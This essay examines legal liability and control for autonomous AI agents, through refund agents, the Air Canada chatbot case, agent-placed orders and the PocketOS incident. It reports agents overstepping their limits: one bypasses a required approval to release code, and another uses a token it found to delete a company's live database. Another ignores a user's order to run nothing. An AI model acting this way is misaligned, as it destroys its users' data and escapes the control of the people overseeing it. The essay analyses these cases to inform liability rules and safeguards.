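# Liability, control and escalation when AI systems act as autonomous agents

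## What changes when software acts for itself

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools, without a human approving each one. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers, buy goods and move data between computer systems. Agents sometimes cause harm, for example by buying the wrong thing, deleting a file or exposing private records. Liability is the legal responsibility to compensate for such harm, usually with money. It is hard to settle for agents because several companies are involved in each one, and because the harmful act may be one that no person chose. Two related practical problems are keeping an agent within limits while it runs and stopping its actions from growing into larger losses or conflicts.

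### One refund, done with a tool and then by an agent

Suppose a customer orders a blue kettle and receives a red one. In a shop where software is only a tool, an employee reads the complaint, looks up the order, decides whether to believe the customer, chooses between a replacement and a refund, and enters the amount. AI can speed up this work without changing who decides. At the cosmetics company L'Oréal, an adviser issuing a discount code used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes and now types a prompt, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026).

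*Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) describes an update to Amazon's customer-service software in which an AI agent verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item arrived, generates a return address and issues the refund. The agent brings in a human only when the amount exceeds a limit the company approved beforehand, or when the case needs human judgment. The software can also start a return before the customer asks, if the customer's browsing suggests a wrong delivery. Amazon says the software correctly recognises why someone is calling more than 90% of the time, which could still mean it is wrong in nearly one call in ten.

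The software now decides when to begin, whether to believe the customer and, within the limit, whether to pay. It also applies the test for whether a human needs to review the case. People at the retailer still make decisions, but they make them earlier and for many cases at once. A manager sets a refund limit in March, and in June the agent applies it to a customer whom nobody at the company has thought about. If the agent pays the wrong people, somebody at the company will have approved the limit, but no employee will have approved any of those payments.

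### What counts as an agent

Experts have no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and a working group of lawyers, identifies three features that matter for liability. Autonomy is the degree to which the system runs without human intervention between instruction and outcome. A system that needs approval for every step has less autonomy than one whose owner checks only the result. Planning is the ability to break a goal into smaller tasks, choose among courses of action and try another when one fails. Action is the ability to change things outside the system, usually through tools such as a payment connection or a program that edits a database. These tools are mostly ordinary code that does the same thing every time, but the model may choose among them differently from one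 run to the next. The range of tools available to the model largely determines how much damage a mistake can do.

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that can draft a travel itinerary and an agent that can also book the trip and check it against the traveller's other appointments. A bad itinerary does little harm until someone acts on it, and with a chatbot, a person has a chance to notice the error before doing so.

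*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares conventional software to a vending machine, because the programmer fixes in advance what each input will produce. A spam filter that learns from examples develops its own rules, so nobody wrote the rule that sent a particular message to the junk folder. Agents also use learned rules, and they have the added power to act. Herbosch counts partly supervised systems as agents too, which seems right for legal purposes. The refund software is still an agent even though it needs approval before paying out a large sum.

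METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how much work an agent can finish alone. Its measure, the "time horizon", is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and it has lengthened since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities models need for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

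METR's time horizons measure how long tasks take a human, not how long the agent runs, and most of the tasks involve software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained, so the fair comparison is with a new hire or freelancer rather than an employee who already knows the project. The trend is also more certain than the exact length of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

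### The parties behind an agent

Several businesses usually stand between the AI model and the customer with the wrong kettle. The table applies the IMDA working group's categories to the refund example.

| Party | Role in the refund | What it can change | What it usually cannot see or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the AI model | Training data, safety tests, built-in safeguards | The agent's eventual job; how others adapt or instruct the model |
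| Tool provider | Supplies the payment connection | How the tool works, who may use it and how often | When and why the agent will call on it |
| Platform | Supplies the software for building agents | Terms of use, security, which models it hosts | The finished agent and its uses |
| System builder | Builds the refund agent and sells it | Instructions, choice of tools, order of steps, approval features | How far the retailer relies on it; the quality of the retailer's data |
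| Deployer | The retailer | Permissions, refund limits, human oversight, choice of task | Flaws inside a system it bought ready-made |
| User | The customer who asks for the refund | The request, and any approvals the system offers | The agent's design and permissions |
| Third party | A stranger whose address the agent exposes | Almost nothing | The whole chain |

One company can hold several of these roles. A retailer that builds its own agent is both system builder and deployer, so there are fewer other parties it can hold responsible. In general, the parties at the top of the chain have the most control over the model's basic behaviour, and those near the bottom know the most about the particular job. The retailer knows its refund policy thoroughly but cannot retrain the model to be more cautious. The developer could do that, but it doesn't know about the kettle.

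Businesses outside the chain also have trouble establishing what an agent was authorised to do. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). If the shopper disputes the payment, the bank can't tell from its own records whether the shopper authorised it.

### Five ways to make someone pay

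**Contract.** A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. A shop that promises refunds within 30 days owes one to the buyer of the wrong kettle, even if nobody was careless. Companies in the chain can also agree in advance by contract who bears which loss. In IMDA's example, a business has agents that buy goods all week and a human who reviews the purchases once a week, so it might negotiate a right to reverse any purchase within seven days. But a contract ordinarily binds and protects only those who made it, so it doesn't help the stranger whose address was exposed. A seller with strong bargaining power can also warn that agents sometimes behave unexpectedly and leave the customer to carry the risk, although some laws limit such disclaimers.

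**Negligence** is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. If a shopkeeper leaves a puddle by the door all morning and a visitor slips and breaks a wrist, the visitor must show that the shopkeeper owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable shopkeeper, and so caused an injury of a foreseeable type. To decide what was reasonable, courts look at industry practice, research and official guidance, according to Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank. Negligence rules often exclude pure economic loss, which is financial loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage. This exclusion matters a lot for AI agents because much of the harm they can cause is purely financial.

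Under **vicarious liability**, one person answers for a wrong that another commits. If a bakery's driver hits a parked car on the delivery round, the car's owner can sue the bakery even if it chose and trained the driver well. One practical reason for the rule is that the driver may be judgment-proof (too poor to pay what a court awards). The rule is difficult to apply to AI because it requires a wrong by the employee, and software is not a legal person that can commit one. The word "agent" adds to the confusion because in law it means a person whom someone else, the principal, authorises to deal with others on their behalf. IMDA's group briefly considered using agency law for attribution, the legal step of treating an AI agent's act as the act of a person or company, but chose to concentrate on contract and negligence.

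**Product liability.** If a kettle's handle snaps in normal use and boiling water scalds the owner, the owner generally has to prove under product liability that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the burn, but not that the manufacturer was careless. For an agent, lawyers have to ask whether software is a product, and what counts as a defect in something that may behave differently each time it runs. Herbosch suggests that courts could treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, much like a bad batch of plastic in the kettle's handle.

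Product liability is a form of strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. A firm blasting rock beside a house may have to pay for cracked windows however carefully it worked. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water burst from a reservoir and flooded a neighbouring mine, and the reservoir's owner had to pay. Some of the Singapore lawyers found it useful to compare an agent that strays from its task to escaping water. Others doubted that agents are dangerous enough to justify the comparison, and worried that the rule would treat firms that invest in safeguards the same as firms that don't. The reply was that the careful firms also knew their agents were unpredictable when they released them.

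### What these rules take for granted

Liability rules developed around people and fairly predictable machines. They usually assume a person with intentions, foreseeable conduct, someone in control, and a cause a court can trace. No single rule needs all four (strict liability largely does without intention), but an AI agent makes each harder to rely on.

Intention matters most in contract and in claims about false statements, where the outcome can depend on what someone meant or knew. If an agent follows its instructions, a court can treat the act as carrying out the intention of whoever gave them. If it departs from them, there may be no human intention behind the act. Singapore's courts faced a simpler version of this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a glitch led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority held the trades binding,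 based on what the programmer knew when writing the code. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader would have seen an obvious mistake. The majority's test is hard to apply to agents because those programs followed fixed rules, whereas an agent's programmer may never have considered the choice in dispute.

Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person would have expected that kind of harm. Courts generally require the type of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, so software can be unpredictable and still cause foreseeable harm. IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts. Its deployer might not expect theft, but would expect that a trading agent can cause financial loss. Foreseeability is harder to establish when a general-purpose agent causes a type of harm that nobody connected with its task. Some lawyers argue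 that even this harm is foreseeable, because everyone knows agents do surprising things. That argument seems too easy, because a deployer can't work out what to guard against from a general expectation that something may go wrong.

A driver controls a car directly, but control over an AI agent is divided among its developer, provider, deployer and user. Human approval, the form of control people most often propose to strengthen, becomes less effective as the agent works faster. A supervisor who must approve 500 refunds an hour has about seven seconds for each. Interface argues that liability should move towards developers and providers as autonomy grows and the user's control shrinks. This fits cases where the user cannot intervene, but it fits less well where a deployer deliberately chose broad permissions for a job the developer knew nothing about.

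Tracing the cause may be the hardest part for the person harmed. An agent's act can result from a combination of its training, the builder's design, a tool and the user's wording, and some of the evidence will be a trade secret. The written reasoning that many models produce may not reflect what led to the action. Interface adds that agents can delegate work to other agents, and that victims may not even know an agent was involved. Herbosch thinks such difficulties call for refinements to the law rather than an overhaul, because courts already handle uncertain causes in medical malpractice, where it can be unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient. That comparison helps with uncertainty about what would have happened otherwise, but it is less useful when claimants cannot find out whose part of the system failed, since a patient can usually at least name the hospital.

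### Three forms of escalation

Escalation is a series of events in which each step increases the force used or the potential harm. Escalation involving agents takes three forms, which need different controls.

In one form, a single agent turns to more drastic means when something blocks its task. IMDA's group heard of a coding agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the release. The engineer was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix. This can happen without anyone telling an agent to break rules, as long as it still has its goal when the permitted route is closed. METR has investigated a far more serious case, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The natural defences are narrow permissions and containment, which is the technical isolation of an agent from systems outside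 its task.

Automated systems can also escalate by reacting to each other. Suppose two sellers offer the same kettle. One seller's software always sets its price 10% above its rival's, and the rival's software always matches. After ten rounds the price has more than doubled, although each program has done exactly what its owner asked. Testing either program alone would reveal nothing wrong, so the remedy has to apply to their interaction, such as a price ceiling or a forced pause.

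An agent's actions can also cause conflict between governments. Suppose an agent working for a private company breaks into another country's tax office while looking for data. Officials there may have only hours to judge whether a hostile state ordered the intrusion, and they may retaliate before anyone establishes that it didn't. The danger then depends on what they believe about the intrusion, and may far exceed the damage to the tax office's computers. A court can order the company to pay for that damage years later, but this will not undo the retaliation.

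## The airline chatbot: when a company is bound by what its agent says

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal decision, concerns whether a company is responsible for what its software tells a customer. It is a simple case to start with because the chatbot only answered questions and could not book, buy or refund anything. Agents that place orders also raise the question of whether the company has to honour the deal.

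### A refund for a funeral trip

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced fares the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. According to the chatbot's reply, a customer who had already travelled could still get the lower rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong. The reply linked to another page of the site, where Air Canada explained that it did not accept claims after travel.

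Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee estimated the bereavement fare at about 380 Canadian dollars each way. Moffatt then paid full price, $794.98 to get there and $845.38 to get back, and applied for the refund on 17 November. Months of emails followed, and in February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. Moffatt claimed $880 from the airline in the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

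Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, interpreted this as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The argument would have been weak even if a person had given the advice, because employers are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers at work.

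Rivers decided the case under negligent misrepresentation, a branch of negligence that covers careless statements. It is one of the main exceptions to the rule against recovering pure economic loss, so Moffatt could use it even though he had lost only money. A claimant has to show a duty of care, carelessness, an untrue or misleading statement, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. The duty followed from the relationship between an airline and its customer, and nobody disputed that the advice was inaccurate. On reliance, Air Canada argued that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one page of the site more than another, or check one against the other.

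The finding of carelessness has less support. Air Canada offered no information about how its chatbot worked, and Rivers inferred a lack of reasonable care largely from the contradiction between the chatbot and the webpage. A company that could show months of testing might fare better, but the decision gives little guidance on how much testing would be enough. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so a company with a clear, well-placed disclaimer could still raise a defence based on its terms.

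Air Canada had to pay $812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what Rivers calculated the bereavement fares would have cost, so in effect Moffatt got the deal the chatbot had described. That is a slightly odd measure for negligence. Negligence damages normally put people where they would have been without the bad advice, and Moffatt's evidence was that without it there would have been no last-minute trip.

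Lawyers cite the case widely, but it has almost no weight as precedent. The tribunal is not a court, and its decisions do not bind courts or even its own members in later cases. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case from written submissions. The legal scholar Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis when he circulated it to colleagues (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman's commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as a small step from older cases on pre-programmed tools. Both assessments seem right. The result is persuasive because it is ordinary, and a higher court would probably reach it too, while examining more closely what careful testing of a chatbot involves.

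### "Users can check for themselves"

A German court has since considered a similar defence from a much larger company. Google's search engine generates summaries, called AI Overviews, and shows them with the usual list of links. For some searches, the summaries tied two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other companies. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), Google answered the publishers' complaint by email, saying that it could not process it and directing them to an online form. When they used the form, Google asked them for more information.

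The court ruled against Google on 28 May 2026. Its order, an interim injunction (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026), requires Google to stop making the claims and awards the publishers no damages. Google can be fined up to €250,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026).

German courts had previously limited the liability of search engines because they only help people find what others have written. The Munich judges did not extend this protection to AI Overviews. Google's software had generated new text for the summaries, which contained accusations that appeared in none of the linked pages. The owners of those pages had never made the accusations, so if Google were not liable for them, nobody would be.

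At the hearing, Google argued that users could follow the links and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court replied that whoever makes a statement is not normally excused because readers could disprove it by further research. The court found the summary complete and understandable on its own, much like a newspaper teaser, for which a publisher is liable even if readers never open the article. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its benefit if people generally regarded it as unreliable.

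The defence is also weak in the Munich case because telling users to be careful does not protect third parties. In *Moffatt*, the person who could have checked was the one who lost money, whereas in Munich a stranger searching for the publishers could check, but the publishers bore the harm if the stranger didn't.

The ruling comes from a regional court and was not final when Google responded to it. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that the company was set to appeal.

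### Authority, and why software can't have it

When an agent orders goods, the seller will usually want the price rather than compensation for bad advice, and its right to the price depends on whether there is a contract. If the agent is human, the law of agency determines whether the principal is bound. The agent can bind the principal with either of two kinds of authority.

Actual authority is what the principal has permitted. It can be express, as when an office manager tells a clerk to spend up to $500 on paper, or implied, such as permission to choose a delivery date. Apparent authority exists when something the principal said or did leads the seller to reasonably believe that the clerk may place the order. If the manager introduced the clerk to the seller as "our head of purchasing", the office may have to pay for a $5,000 order despite the private limit. The clerk's own assurances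 are not enough, because otherwise anyone could create authority by claiming it.

Agency is a legal relationship in which both sides consent and the agent owes the principal loyalty and obedience. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense, because software is not a legal person and can neither consent nor owe a duty. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, therefore treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. This puts sellers at a disadvantage. If a human clerk had neither kind of authority, the seller could usually sue the clerk for wrongly claiming to have it, but suing a program would be pointless because it owns nothing.

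### How the law treats deals between programs

Legislatures dealt with part of this problem decades ago by treating the program as a tool. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. The Act calls such programs "electronic agents", but the drafters' commentary describes them as tools of the people who use them. The drafters also anticipated software that would act autonomously and left courts room to adapt the definition. Singapore's Electronic Transactions Act similarly provides that a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed each step.

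These laws establish that a contract can exist, but they give much less guidance on what happens when a program agrees to something its owner never wanted. The US Act lets a person cancel an accidental order, such as one where they typed 100 instead of 10, in some cases where the seller's website gave no chance to correct the error. That rule doesn't cover someone whose own software makes the mistake.

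*Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore cryptocurrency case, is the best-known decision on a mistake of that kind. Quoine ran an exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of ten bitcoin for one ether, when the normal price was about 0.04 bitcoin, in case the program could not find enough market data. In April 2017, an oversight at Quoine cut off its own pricing software from outside data, and most of the offers on the exchange disappeared. Quoine's system then calculated that some customers who had traded with borrowed money no longer had enough security, and automatically closed their positions at the only price available, B2C2's fallback. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

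Quoine argued that the customers would never have knowingly agreed to such a price. In Singapore, as in England, a one-sided mistake like that can undo a contract if the other side knew about it. But programs made the trades on both sides, and programs don't know things, so the majority of the Court of Appeal considered the programmer's state of mind from the writing of the code until the trades took place. The programmer had not set the fallback price in order to exploit anyone's mistake, so the contracts stood. Jonathan Mance dissented, preferring the test of the reasonable trader.

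### A $500 limit and a $5,000 order

Suppose the same office gives the job to an AI agent and tells it to spend up to $500 on paper, enough for ten boxes at $50 each. The office has connected the agent to its account with the seller. The agent orders 100 boxes for $5,000.

The seller can probably hold the office to the deal. Courts judge agreement by what a reasonable person in the seller's position would understand, and the seller received a normal order through the customer's own account. If the agent is a tool, the order is the office's order, and the private limit doesn't change that. If a court borrowed the idea of apparent authority, it would reach the same result, because the office opened the account and let the agent use it. The office may still limit its losses by cancelling quickly. If the seller hasn't shipped the paper and makes 20% on each box, its claim is more likely to be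 for about $1,000 of lost profit than for the full price. A consumer in the European Union would usually have 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase, but a business would not.

The two approaches can lead to different results. If the agent found a new seller and opened an account there by itself, the office might have done nothing to make that seller believe the agent had a $5,000 budget. Agency reasoning would favour the office, while the tool theory would still favour the seller. The tool theory is simpler and gives businesses a reason to set limits that the software cannot exceed. But it can be harsh on a buyer who took reasonable precautions.

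The answer changes if the seller knew about the $500 limit. A seller who knows that a human clerk has no authority to place an order cannot rely on the clerk's apparent authority, and the same reasoning should apply to software. A seller who knew the limit has no reasonable basis for thinking that the office agreed to pay $5,000. Proving what the seller knew is harder. The seller can see a limit sent with the order or the payment, but not one in the agent's private instructions. If the seller's software received the limit and did not act on it, a court would have to decide whether the seller knew of a limit that no employee had read.

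An obvious mistake can also release the office from the order. Suppose the order for 100 boxes came with a delivery note reading "ten boxes, as usual". A human sales clerk who noticed the contradiction and shipped 100 boxes anyway would be taking advantage of an error. In another Singapore case, *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), a website mistakenly offered printers worth $3,854 for $66. Six buyers ordered 1,606 printers and received automatic confirmations, but the court refused to enforce the contracts because the buyers knew the price was wrong. A large order alone is much weaker evidence of a mistake, since offices sometimes buy 100 boxes of paper.

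If the seller's side is automated too, the disagreement in *Quoine* could decide the case. The seller's programmer wrote the checkout code long before this order and had no thought of exploiting it, so the contract would probably be binding under the majority's test. Mance's test would take account of the delivery note, which any person would have understood. Mance's approach seems better suited to AI agents, because under the majority's test a seller could improve its legal position by making sure that no employee looks at the orders.

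The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) offers lawmakers a similar answer. Under an optional article, one party cannot rely on an automated action if the other party could not reasonably have expected it and the first knew, or should have known, that the other did not expect it. The model law has no force until a country adopts it.

### The hammer and the person holding it

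The claim that an AI agent "went rogue" resembles Air Canada's argument. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rejected that claim at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. He said he would keep resisting the idea that agents "break loose" or have desires of their own. He claimed that when AI companies had said their systems escaped control, audit trails often showed the systems following instructions. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes his conclusion: "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

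These were conference remarks, not an FTC rule. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that no statute or court decision supported them. But California has a statute that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

Ferguson's comparison works well for an agent that does what someone told it to do, but less well for the paper order, because the office said $500. A better reason for holding the office responsible is that it gave the agent access to the account. Brinsa argues more generally that an agent may come up with its own steps, but people give it the power to carry them out. This doesn't settle which people should be liable. Ferguson suggested that developers should be liable when they instruct agents in security tests that lead to hacks, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. Hennis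 (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, observes that when a business uses an agent, the person instructing it is often on the business's own staff.

Ferguson has also taken a narrower view of developers' liability than the hammer suggests. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, arguing that the maker of a tool with lawful uses is liable only if it knows or has reason to know of a customer's unlawful purpose. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in 2025. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, expects that companies will now need detailed logs of who authorised each task and with what permissions. Five days after the Austin event, a senior FTC official announced an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs, with plans to compel their executives to testify.

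## The deleted database: permissions, contracts and who bears the loss

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage their bookings, payments and vehicle records. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. Unlike an agent's order for too much paper, which gives the seller a claim for the price, the deletion left nobody with a deal to enforce, so the legal question is who bears the loss. Contracts between the companies involved had largely settled that before the agent started work.

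### What happened

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the first account a day later, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the software where programmers test changes. Customers use a separate live version, the production environment. Both ran on Railway, a cloud company that rents out computing and storage.

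The agent encountered a credential mismatch (roughly, a key that didn't fit the system it was meant for). It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the cloud equivalent of a hard drive. For that it needed an API token, which works as a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, without knowing that it also worked for every other command on the account. Railway's system carried out the agent's single deletion request without asking for confirmation, and the live database was gone in nine seconds.

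Railway's ordinary backups also seemed to be gone, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered it on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact, according to Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026). Crane had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and received a reply, but the rental firms still went without their records for well over a day.

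*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, explains that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site. The deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable on screen. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The remaining loss was therefore a weekend of disrupted business and emergency work, and Crane did not put a figure on it.

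### How a failed login became a deletion

A single agent escalated its means while its task stayed the same. The mismatch blocked the task, and deleting a volume looked like a way past it. The deletion needed a token, so the agent searched and found one, which extended its power from a test system to the whole account. Coding agents are useful because they try another route when one fails, since most bugs take several attempts. This becomes dangerous when one available route is to use a powerful token that someone left in a file.

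When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. This reply, which Crane treats as a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, and the commands it ran are better evidence. A model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, and an angry question about broken rules makes an apology a likely answer.

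One rule quoted in the reply prohibited destructive "git" commands, which act on a project's stored code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, but a person would see that the reason for the rule applied even more strongly to a database. Nothing in the software enforced either the rule or the reason behind it. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", which seems right. They make bad behaviour less likely, but that is not enough protection for a company whose business depends on a database.

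### What each company could have done

Anthropic could train its models to stop and ask before destroying anything, and to use only the credentials they were given for the task. Every customer would benefit, but all would face more interruptions, including those who do want old test data deleted. Training also can't teach a model which of a particular customer's volumes are live.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (November 2026 version) make the customer responsible for judging where human review is appropriate. The terms exclude lost profits and lost data, and cap other damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, even for negligence or strict product liability. The customer is the business that buys access to the model, here presumably Anysphere. PocketOS would then have no contract with Anthropic to sue on, but would not be bound by the cap. It could sue for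 negligence, though the rule against recovering pure economic loss would be a serious obstacle.

Anysphere was better placed to stop this command, because its software ran it. According to Crane, Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails that could stop commands that might destroy production environments. Crane also says that in December 2025 a Cursor team member admitted to a critical bug, after an agent kept running commands even though the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". But good filtering is harder than the advertising suggests. The deletion was an ordinary web request containing the word "volumeDelete". Blocking every web request would interrupt a lot of harmless work, while blocking only requests that contain dangerous words would require a list of the terms every cloud company uses.

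The September 2026 version of Anysphere's *Terms of Service* leaves users with all the risks of relying on the tool's output. Users who let it run code automatically also accept the risk of data loss. The terms exclude liability for indirect losses such as lost profits, and cap liability for other losses at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. If a company has negotiated its own agreement, that agreement applies instead.

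Some of these terms were already in place when PocketOS lost its data. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, dates the clause on users' risks to June 2025, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, describes similar wording in a version effective from January 2026. The agent ran its command without anyone's approval, which suggests that PocketOS had allowed automatic execution, but Crane's post does not mention the setting.

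Railway had the easiest remedy. It had already built the delayed-deletion process that Abdelwahab describes. If someone deleted a volume through its website, the deletion took effect after 48 hours, and the customer could cancel it before then. The agent used an older route that bypassed this delay. By 28 April Railway had extended the delay to that route, which meant storing unwanted data for two more days.

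Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit what a token could do. Crane says they couldn't. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious and steered people towards the broadest. They may be talking about different limits. Railway's narrower tokens covered a single workspace, project or environment, while Crane wanted one that could only change web addresses. A token limited to the live project might still have been able to delete the live database.

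Railway's summary of its *Terms of Service* lists caps on damages, compulsory arbitration, a ban on class actions, and a duty on customers to defend Railway against certain third-party claims. It also lists customers' responsibility for the security of their credentials, which would probably be Railway's best defence against PocketOS. A larger customer may be under Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement*, which a business accepts simply by using the service.

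PocketOS could have stored the token where the agent could not read it, and kept a recent backup with another company. Both would have taken a few hours and added a modest monthly bill. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the deletion partly to a decision to give the agent access to production code. That goes further than Crane's account, in which PocketOS left a working key within reach by mistake. Not all other Railway customers were sympathetic. One reply in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, said that people who don't leave a live key in a random file should be fine.

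Economists who study liability often ask which party could have avoided the harm most cheaply. On these facts, Railway best fits that description, because one change to its software protected every customer, whereas each customer would have had to discover the gap alone. PocketOS comes second, but the published terms put most of the risk on it.

### Why the loss rarely reaches a court

Suppose 50 rental firms each lose $8,000 over a weekend, or $400,000 in total. Each pays its software supplier $300 a month under a contract that caps damages at a year's fees, so each can recover at most $3,600, and the supplier owes up to $180,000. If the supplier pays $200 a month for its coding tool and its contract has the cap in Anysphere's terms, it can recover at most $1,200 from the toolmaker. The rental firms bear $220,000 and the supplier bears nearly all the rest, unless it can recover something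 from its cloud provider. These figures are invented, and they are fairly generous because a clause excluding lost profits might reduce the claims to almost nothing.

Few businesses will spend $50,000 on a case to recover $1,200, so companies settle most of these disputes privately or drop them. Crane contacted lawyers while the data was missing. After it was recovered, he and Railway said they were working together on improvements.

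Liability caps have a reasonable justification. A toolmaker that charges $20 or $200 a month cannot know whether a customer is building a hobby website or a hospital system, and without a cap it would have to charge every customer for the hospital's risk. The customer knows what its data is worth and can pay for backups or insurance. This argument is weaker when the danger lies in the supplier's own design, where the customer cannot see it, and a cap then also gives the supplier less reason to fix the problem. Crane says Railway's customers had been asking for tokens with narrower permissions for years. Railway changed its deletion process within days of a post that, according to Leib, had more than 6.8 million views, so publicity seems to have influenced the company more than the threat of damages did.

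US courts usually enforce liability caps between businesses, but many will not apply them to gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit in a company's standard terms. PocketOS might also argue that Cursor's advertising about guardrails was misleading, although Anysphere's terms include an entire-agreement clause, partly to make that kind of argument harder.

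None of these contracts helps the rental firms. They can sue PocketOS for whatever their own agreements with it allow, but PocketOS is a small company and may be unable to pay. They have no contract with Railway, Anysphere or Anthropic. They could sue those companies in negligence without facing the caps, but they too lost only money. If a rental firm did sue Railway, PocketOS might end up paying because of its duty to defend Railway. New product liability rules in the European Union cover destroyed data, but not data used for professional purposes. The person waiting at the rental counter can realistically claim only from the rental firm.

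### Controls that would have changed the outcome

Because money is so hard to recover, preventing the loss matters more. Most of the ordinary controls predate AI agents, and some slow the work down much more than others.

**Narrow permissions.** If the token could only have changed web addresses, the deletion request would have failed. The agent might then have looked for another token, so companies also need to keep credentials out of files that agents can read. Narrow permissions take some time to set up, and the agent will stop more often because it lacks a permission it needs. Railway now recommends a connection that uses short-lived tokens, leaves none on the user's disk and offers the agent a fixed list of tools. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab's claim that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

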